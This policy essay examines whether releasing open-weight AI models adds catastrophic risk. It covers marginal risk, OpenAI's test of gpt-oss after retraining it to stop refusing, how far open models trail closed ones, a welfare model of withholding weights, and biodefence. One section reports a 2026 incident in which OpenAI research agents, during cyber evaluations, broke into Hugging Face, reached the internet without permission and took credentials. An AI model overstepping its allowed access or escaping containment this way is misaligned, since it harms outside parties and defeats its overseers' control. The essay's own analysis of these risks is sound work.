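Looking at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, makes sense because a release shouldn't be blamed for risk it didn't cause. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe has reached 0.26%, and a developer wants to publish a small translation model that wouldn't change that figure. The total risk may be a reason for governments to act, but blocking the model would deprive people of a useful tool without protecting anyone.

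*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly prefers limits on the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. It recommends measuring that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Absolute terms matter for rare catastrophes too. If an attack would kill 10 million people, raising its yearly chance by 5%, from 0.1% to 0.105%, adds 500 expected deaths a year, while doubling a yearly chance of one in a million adds ten.

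The same paper expresses less confidence about the baseline. A company might include in it the models it expects competitors to release, and then behave recklessly partly because it expects those competitors to be reckless.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the idea more bluntly. It describes a careless laboratory with a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and objects to judging it only by how much it adds to the danger from everyone else. The discussion beneath the post considers three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the chance of at least one catastrophe 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance is still 96%, so each can claim to add only about three percentage points. If each developer's chance were 0.1%, stopping one would remove about a third of the total risk. Marginal risk therefore understates each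 developer's contribution most when the total risk is highest.

Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes, and GovAI calls the approach generally sensible. But measuring marginal risk cannot show whether the total risk after the release is acceptable. A developer can be responsible for the risk its own model adds, but somebody else, probably a government, has to track the total.

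### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed both its absolute and marginal risk. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. But a determined attacker would retrain the model first, so OpenAI did the same and tested the result.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using puzzles from hacking competitions.

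On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the rest. It scored about the same as o3 on separate tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The retrained model was generally more capable than the other open models in the comparison, but often only slightly. On SecureBio's tests, it was about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. Its clearest lead was on a new test that OpenAI built from laboratory procedures that experts had used and that were not available online. On that test, even the version without extra training did significantly better than the other open models. On most of the biology tests, though, at least one existing open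 model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model scored below o3 on the hacking puzzles, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

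OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High capability in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

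### What did the test establish?

The study is good evidence that gpt-oss, with the training methods and tools of August 2025, added little to what open models could already do in biology. The researchers did not retrain the other open models, so they probably underestimated how capable an attacker could make those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. This weakness in the comparison makes the conclusion safer.

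Other weaknesses could make the test understate what attackers can do. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data were limited and its supporting software was simple. A worst-case test shows that an attacker could do at least as well as the testers. The result is an upper limit only if no attacker finds a better method, and attackers can use methods invented years after the release. Casper and colleagues note that fairly simple techniques can raise a model's capabilities well above what its developer advertises, and that testing every possible modification would take too much computing power.

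The result also depends on the threshold used. Raman and colleagues suggest that limits for open models should be well below the level of human experts, perhaps halfway to it, because safeguards are unreliable. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but it beat an approximate expert score on written questions about creating biological threats. It would therefore have exceeded a halfway limit on those questions, although it stayed below OpenAI's overall threshold for High capability. OpenAI's threshold mainly concerns help for novices, not for people with scientific training.

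Most importantly, the study measured capability, which is only one component of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Suppose each group using a given model has a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. If ten groups try in a year, the chance of at least one success is 0.1%. If 1,000 try, it is 9.5%. The model's test scores would be identical in both cases, and they would not show whether a successful attack would kill a hundred people or 10 million. In its paper, OpenAI says it aimed to compare capabilities and find out how far extra training could raise them, and it leaves the final judgement about risk to a wider review.

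OpenAI also warns in the paper that a series of open releases could raise capability to High or beyond without any single large jump, and it recommends considering absolute as well as marginal risk. It expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

### How common is such testing?

In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it adversarially before release. Similarly, in a review for RAND, Paskov and colleagues found that only one of 37 model families followed all four practices they recommend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* nevertheless treats analysis of malicious retraining as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open model.

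A missing test is not evidence that a model is dangerous, since many of the 37 families may be too weak to help an attacker, and developers may have run tests that they did not publish. But without a published test, nobody outside the company can know how much risk a release added, and the next developer will still use that model as part of its baseline. By August 2026, the only frontier open model with a published test of this kind was a year old, and stronger open models were available.

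Governments have not filled the gap. The Trump administration set up a voluntary programme to review AI models before release, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If so, the programme does not cover the models that developers cannot withdraw after release.

### From test scores to an estimate of risk

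Several research groups have tried to connect capability with probability and harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that an assessment needs to closely connect scenarios that trace how a hazard leads to harm with estimates of how likely and how severe each path is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk in each scenario as if language models were unavailable, then again as if they were available. The difference between this pre-AI baseline and the second estimate is the marginal risk. Experts review the baseline estimates, which rely heavily on how often similar events have happened before.

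*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to crimes such as phishing, data theft and ransomware attacks on small businesses. It links the steps of each attack in a Bayesian network, in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. The analysts can then raise the probabilities of the steps that AI makes easier and calculate the effect on the whole attack.

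The method suits these crimes because they happen often enough to provide the starting figures. For a deliberate pandemic, most of the numbers would have to be expert estimates. Modeling the whole attack is still useful because analysts have to state how many people they expect to try, which step they expect AI to make easier, and how many people would die. Critics can then dispute each assumption separately.

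*CENTRY* (2026) accounts for severity by defining risk as the expected harm from an AI system over a stated period. If outcome ω has probability p(ω) and causes harm h(ω), the risk is the sum of p(ω) × h(ω) over all outcomes. It also proposes a risk budget, which limits how much risk each component of a system may contribute.

Expected harm includes unlikely catastrophes but does not distinguish them from frequent small losses. A system that causes ten deaths every year has the same expected harm as one with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing 10 million. Analysts can account for irreversibility only by giving extra weight to losses that nobody can repair or by choosing a long enough period. The period matters a great deal for open models because a developer cannot recall them and so has no obvious reason to count only the first year's risk. A 0.1% yearly risk is about 2% over 20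 years.

Estimating the number of attackers takes a similar effort. Zhang proposes that developers profile possible attackers before publishing a model, because they can do little once it is released. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide users into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of an AI company. They stress that the tiers interact, since a well-resourced group could remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. An assessor who considers only whether a typical user could modify the model would miss this risk.

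The framework was written by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and would itself be covered by the rules. It recommends judging an open model by the most an attacker could get out of it, and setting a lower danger threshold than for a closed model. Assessors then weigh the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they might do so against society's ability to cope. The framework gives no formula for this, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

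Its advice on marginal risk has the weakness that Alaga and Chen describe. It recommends the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and only light checks for models well below it. If the frontier becomes dangerous, a model well below it could also be dangerous and still qualify for light checks. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and by asking developers to review periodically whether the total has changed what is safe to publish.

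The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If an assessor discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, suspension is no longer possible, and the framework relies instead on measures by hosting sites, other developers and the rest of society.

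## If one developer withholds its weights, does the danger fall?

A developer that judges its model too dangerous to publish can keep the weights private, but it cannot stop another company from publishing a similar model. Substitution occurs when an actor who is denied one model gets a comparable capability elsewhere. Supporters of open release often conclude that one company's restraint moves catastrophic risk elsewhere but does not remove it.

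How much the danger falls depends on how soon another developer publishes an equivalent model. Suppose open access to some capability raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people from 0.1% to 0.2%. If one developer withholds its model and another publishes an equivalent five months later, the delay prevents about 4,200 expected deaths in total. If nobody ever published an equivalent, withholding the model would prevent 10,000 expected deaths every year.

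For a company with a closed model, the relevant delay is the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. For a company that usually publishes its weights, it is the time until the next open developer matches it, which may be much shorter.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of general ability. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It had earlier estimated three months. In cybersecurity the lag seems to have shrunk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

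The lag also varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result on visual reasoning about furniture assembly, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different general index.

| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | Best available, on average | 4 months |
| General index, yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
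| Short cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated networks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | Best available | About 7 months |

The true gap between open and closed models may be larger than Epoch's estimate of four months. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* warns that this estimate relies on a generous definition of catching up. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An open model that matches an older closed model also still trails the newest one. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, while the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

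Lower prices partly make up for the difference in ability. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can make many more attempts with a cheaper model, though V4-Pro also got less far.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI opened paid access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautions that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model does real work.

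British and American government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average on the 32-step company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

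K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, despite the wide gap between those averages. If its true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. One success in ten is weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Still, when a single success is enough, the date an open model can first complete an attack matters more than the date it matches the average closed model.

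The security company Irregular found something similar in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 solved at least one of a set of tasks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models had first solved some of these tasks in early 2026 and were still clearly more reliable than K3 on the hardest ones.

If Moonshot had withheld K3, the best open model for cyberattacks would probably still have been GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released the month before. Withholding K3 would therefore have delayed a real improvement, but perhaps not for long, because open developers were overtaking one another so quickly.

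### Could the lag differ in biology?

AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results. The four-month lag is also an average over many skills, so an open model could be nearly level with closed ones in one field and a year behind in another. For a catastrophic attack, the important date is when an open model first gives enough help to make a difference.

Closed models may have passed a worrying level on one written test some time ago. SecureBio gave its virology troubleshooting test to a version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the model outscored every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February, had already done so. If open models trail by four to seven months on this test too, one would have matched Gemini between June and September 2026. But the trial by Hong and colleagues showed that strong written scores do not necessarily lead to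 success in the lab.

There is little direct evidence about the lag in biology. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older, on tests of drug research and biological data analysis. These tests don't directly measure help with pathogens. LatchBio also found that K3 spent much of its reasoning on what a grader might want, even when there was no grader, so its scores may not reflect how well it would do ordinary work.

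Developers can also change the lag deliberately. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that once models become dangerous in biology, open developers could leave certain branches of science out of the training data and still produce a useful model. That would lengthen the lag in biology without affecting it elsewhere. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in specialised biological models after such filtering.

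Many specialised biological models are already open, so there may be no lag for those tools. Outsiders may be unable to measure the lag for closed models. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) notes that limiting access to biological models may prevent some misuse but also makes their capabilities harder to see.

### A model of who gets delayed

Even an accurate estimate of the lag would not show whether withholding helps, because withholding may delay defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries act mainly when access is easy. Defenders are spread across many organisations, some with little money.

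When a developer withholds its weights, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at the rate λ_S and defenders at the rate λ_D. The average wait is one divided by the rate, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ_S of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate λ_D of 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from release.

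That result gives only limited support to open release. Opportunistic adversaries have the fewest alternatives, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. It is also a strong assumption in biology that a model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, because an attacker may be able to use its help long before defenders can turn similar help into a vaccine.

To compare policies, Commey calculates social welfare W for each policy r:

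W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here b is the flow of benefits and H is the flow of harm, including opportunistic misuse. The integral adds them up over all future time, and the discount rate ρ makes later years count less. I is a one-time loss for harm that arises because nobody can recall the weights.

### When is control better at every rate?

In a simpler version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to what adversaries can do, Commey finds a threshold. Let Ψ be the welfare from open release minus the welfare from controlled access. Then

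Ψ(λ_S) = Ψ(0) + K × λ_S / (λ_S + ρ)

Ψ(0) is the difference if adversaries could never find a substitute. K is the total discounted harm they could do if they had the capability from the start. As λ_S rises, withholding prevents less of that harm, and the case for release improves. But the fraction never reaches 1, so the improvement is always less than K.

If Ψ(0) is negative but smaller in magnitude than K, there is one threshold for the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. Control is better below it and release is better above it. Each extra unit of irreversible loss lowers Ψ(0) by one unit. The table uses invented values, with K at 3 and ρ at Commey's baseline of 0.35.

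| One-time loss from release | Ψ(0) | Threshold rate | Release is better if adversaries wait, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.70 a year | Less than 17 months |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.75 a year | Less than 7 months |
| 2.0 | −3.0 | None | Never |

In the last row, controlled access is better at every substitution rate. Withholding the weights would still prevent the irreversible loss, even if sophisticated adversaries found a substitute so quickly that withholding did not stop them. A large amount of opportunistic misuse can also make controlled access better at every rate, while large benefits from openness can make release better at every rate.

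This directly answers the claim that substitution makes restraint pointless, but it assumes that Commey's one-time loss doesn't shrink as substitutes become easier to find. Supporters of open release can reasonably dispute that assumption. If the substitute is another open model, anyone can download it too, and most of the irreversible loss may happen anyway. The result is more convincing when adversaries would get their substitute by theft or secret development, because most people would then still lack the capability.

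Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But a release such as Kimi K3 reaches both groups on the same day, so either can gain a head start from it only by deploying it faster.

### What do the 2,048 combinations show?

Commey then ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions about thirteen inputs, and recorded which of four policies came out best in each. Under the defender-first policy, selected defenders get the AI model before the public does. The other two columns show how the results changed when Commey narrowed or widened the range for every input.

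| Policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | Largest share | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first, then open | – | 31.3% | – |
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the assumptions that Commey chose to try, so they do not mean that safeguarded release has a 43.6% chance of being the right policy. Widening the ranges brought controlled access almost level with safeguarded release. Within the main ranges, controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

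For catastrophic risk, the range of values tested for irreversible losses matters most. In Commey's baseline, safeguarded release has a one-time loss of 0.38 and beats controlled access by 0.35 units of welfare. A loss above about 0.73 would therefore reverse the ranking of those two policies, although the defender-first policy would still beat both. The main ranges stop at 0.65 for safeguarded release. Nobody has worked out how large a loss a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic would be in these units, and it could easily be far outside the range. Commey acknowledges that the size of catastrophic losses is an input to the model and suggests that future work link rare losses to the lasting availability of weights.

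### Can closed development cause a catastrophe?

Keeping weights private has its own dangers, although most people in this debate consider it the cautious choice. antirez, who thinks AI could cause human extinction, ranks open models among the mildest risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading AI company while staff are testing a new model.

He also worries about leaks. The weights of a closed model take up only a few terabytes, so one employee with access could copy them. Open models come out after testing, and usually after comparable closed models have been in use for months, whereas a leak could release a more powerful model before testing is finished. But a leak may never happen, while publication is certain to make the weights available. A thief may also keep the weights secret, which would limit their use to one group.

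A closed model can also be a single point of failure. On 12 June 2026, the American Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers worldwide. An organisation running an open model on its own computers would have kept working. Such an interruption is recoverable by itself, but it could contribute to a catastrophe if many hospitals, laboratories or security teams lost the same tool during an attack.

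Commey's baseline sets the one-time loss from closed systems at zero. That loss varied across the 2,048 combinations, and controlled access was best in 25.8% of cases when the loss was in the lowest quarter of its range and 12.7% when it was in the highest. An analyst who counts irreversible losses only for open systems will make closure look better than it may be.

Concentrated power is harder to assess. A company or government with sole control of a very capable AI system might use it to take power permanently, which could produce the unrecoverable dystopia that Ord lists as an existential catastrophe. antirez objects that a few chief executives are making decisions for humanity without any mandate.

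Open weights may be a weak check on such power. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so most people who can download it cannot run it on their own hardware. A leading company would also still have newer models and far more computing power. antirez himself notes that no country has yet turned an early technological lead into a permanent advantage. He proposes an international safety body, recognised by governments, which could oversee closed companies without requiring them to publish anything.

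### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest recent accident in closed development happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal cyber evaluations that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, OpenAI's later investigation identified IM1, a research model the company had never released, as the main driver. It also described agents that collaborated and reached the internet without permission.

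Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. Fortune (2026) describes the attack as one of the first real examples of a fully autonomous AI intrusion.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. The company, quoted in The Stack, said closed models' safeguards blocked the work because the material contained real attack commands. It then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data away from outside companies.

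The incident is evidence that withholding weights does not guarantee safety. Keeping IM1's weights private did not prevent harm to an outside company, and the safeguards on closed models hindered the victim. But publishing IM1 would not have prevented the break-in either, and would have let anyone run a similar attack. Open developers also test powerful models privately before releasing them, so they could have the same kind of accident. Better containment during testing would address the danger whether or not a developer publishes its weights.

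The episode is also limited evidence about how much defenders need open models, because nobody tested how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified investigators an emergency mode with fewer restrictions, as an alternative to a self-hosted model. SC Media reports that Hugging Face advised defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own systems before an incident. Hugging Face did not ask providers to remove safeguards from hosted models.

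### What does closure preserve?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic shared some of its findings with authorities and other companies.

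A developer that withholds its weights can monitor and ban users, but these controls are imperfect. McPhillips notes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the people in Anthropic's five biological cases had first got around its regional blocks. Once banned from Claude, they could have turned to an open model. Even when monitoring doesn't stop someone, it can still help the developer warn the authorities.

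Withholding weights is likely to delay unskilled attackers most. A state can train its own model or steal one, but someone acting alone usually has to wait for a capable model that is easy to get and will help with an attack. Even removable safeguards can discourage casual users, and Commey assumes in the baseline case that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. But altered versions without safeguards are easy to find. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for such versions.

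Hardware requirements can extend the delay. An unskilled attacker who cannot afford 64 processors would probably have to use Kimi K3 through a hosting company, which could monitor its customers and ban them much as a closed developer does. That protection lasts only until somebody publishes a smaller model with similar abilities or a host decides not to monitor its customers.

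## Can preparation make a successful attack survivable?

One premise of the argument against relying on average parity is that a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Preparation can make that premise false. If a country can quickly contain an outbreak or restart its power grid, an attacker may carry out a plan in full and still not cause a catastrophe.

If 100 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Suppose preparation stops nine out of ten successful attacks from becoming catastrophes. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 attempts falls to 9.5%, even with just as many equally capable attackers. The survivors of a contained attack can also study what went wrong and strengthen their defences, as a bank does after a fraud.

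### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) divides defences into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience, in the paper's narrow sense, stops a global catastrophe from leading to extinction, for example because some communities are isolated or have years of stored food. Most writers on AI use "resilience" more broadly, for the capacity to absorb a successful attack, keep essential functions going and recover.

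A threat causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so the chance is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. If each chance is 10%, the threat gets past all three layers 0.1% of the time. The same multiplication applies to smaller disasters that have to get past several defences.

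Halving any of the three probabilities halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare how many times they could halve each one for a given cost. The cheapest improvements to any layer run out eventually, so a large budget should usually cover all three. They make an exception for layers that nobody can do much to improve, such as the response to a large asteroid after it hits.

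The 0.1% figure is correct only if each layer still has a 10% chance of failing when the others have failed. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of an event that disables all three layers at once, such as a long blackout that stops laboratories, vaccine factories and hospitals. The chance of total failure is then 2% plus 0.1% of the remaining 98%, or about 2.1%. Halving one layer's failure rate would lower the total only to 2.05%, while halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to 1.1%.

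Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers, but describe how serious these can be. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened after a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another. The second airport became so congested that planes had to taxi along the runway, and two collided. Planners can cheaply remove some causes that would make several layers fail together, for example by keeping instructions for a power cut somewhere other than on a computer.

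An engineered pandemic is a "cascading" risk in their scheme because it grows through many moderate steps. Defenders have many chances to intervene, and early intervention helps most. An attack on a weak point in infrastructure is a "leverage" risk, which does great damage in very few steps. Defenders have little time to react, but blocking a single step may be enough to stop the attack.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

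Screening DNA orders is part of the prevention layer. Engineering a virus almost always requires synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. Companies that screen compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, reports that researchers examined more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene and found none as promising.

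For two decades, governments relied on companies to screen voluntarily. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, argues for binding rules in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* because suppliers that skip the checks can win business from those that screen. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

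The White House issued a narrower rule on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check orders and customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. It does not cover privately funded buyers, and a future administration could revise it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

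People who favour screening disagree about whether partial coverage helps. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* applies the weakest-link rule, warning that a single lax supplier could defeat the system for everyone. It estimates that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers. IFP replies that screening can also deter attackers and help the police find them. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars had it.

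A simple calculation shows what each side assumes. Suppose suppliers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will always get an order through. One who picks a supplier at random will succeed 82% of the time if 20% of suppliers screen, and 28% of the time if 80% do. At 80% coverage, a random attacker who can keep trying after a refusal has a 63% chance of getting at least one of three orders through, but if the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28%.

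IFP's own, more detailed model shows a similar pattern. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly above 50% to 60%. IFP therefore wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and wants attackers to remain unsure which ones do. The new American rule may make that uncertainty harder to maintain, since researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know which suppliers are certified.

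Screening costs little compared with a pandemic. IFP cites a British analysis that put the benefit of compulsory screening at £3.50 for every £1 spent. But screening is not a complete barrier. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the American rule, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter pathogens without making their DNA from scratch, and that the rule leaves out synthesisers already in use. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

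### Slowing an outbreak

If an attacker gets past these checks and releases a pathogen, the outcome depends largely on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Defenders need to bring it below one.

Suppose a new disease has a reproduction number of 3. One measure, such as widespread use of good respirators, halves transmission, which lowers the number to 1.5. A second, such as cleaner indoor air, cuts the remainder by 40%, to 0.9. The table starts with 1,000 infections and shows how many new ones occur after ten rounds of transmission, ignoring any slowdown as people become immune.

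| Measures in place | Reproduction number | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| First measure only | 1.5 | About 58,000 |
| Both measures | 0.9 | About 350 |

With both measures in place, about 10,000 people catch the disease before the outbreak dies out. Many of them may die, but the attack does not cause a pandemic. Neither measure alone would have ended the outbreak, so anyone who tested just one by that standard would have judged it a failure.

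Small shortfalls can change the result. If the second measure cuts transmission by 30% instead of 40%, the reproduction number is 1.05 and the outbreak keeps growing. The measures also have to reach the places where people infect one another. If half of all transmission happens at home, where few people wear respirators, even perfect protection everywhere else leaves the reproduction number at 1.5.

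If most people have not been infected or vaccinated, the reproduction number returns to about 3 when containment measures stop. Containment can end an outbreak only if it stops every chain of infection. Otherwise, it gives researchers time to develop a vaccine. If nobody can develop one, people may have to live with the disease or the precautions indefinitely.

**Genomic surveillance** lets defenders notice an outbreak sooner. Laboratories look for genetic material from pathogens in sewage or in samples from patients and travellers. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had seen anyone paralysed by it. Health services offered booster vaccines to children aged one to nine, and London recorded no case of paralysis.

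That test was for a known virus. To detect an unfamiliar one, laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample, but a new virus may make up a tiny fraction of it. Suppose a system detects a virus only after one person in 1,000 has caught it. In a city of 10 million, that means 10,000 infections, or about 66 days of spread from a single case if infections double every five days. A system ten times as sensitive would detect the virus about 17 days earlier. Several countries monitor sewage for particular diseases, but few routinely check it for unknown ones.

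**Protective equipment** can work against an unidentified pathogen. An N95 respirator filters at least 95% of test particles, though a poor fit lets air leak around the edges. But in a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign that raised mask use from 13% to 42% reduced confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 by only about 9%. Those were cloth and surgical masks, and most people still didn't wear one, so the result is weak evidence of what good respirators could do if nearly everyone wore them. It does suggest that a campaign alone would fall far short of halving transmission.

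Respirators could do the most good if they go to workers who supply food, water and electricity. If those workers stay home because they lack protection, a pandemic can also cause infrastructure to fail. Reusable respirators for 50 million such workers would cost $1.5 billion, assuming a price of $30 each.

**Air cleaning** protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet light disables many of the microbes in them. In an experiment in Lima, researchers piped air from a hospital's tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. The infection rate was 35% among animals that breathed untreated air and 9.5% among those that breathed air from the ward while ultraviolet lamps were on.

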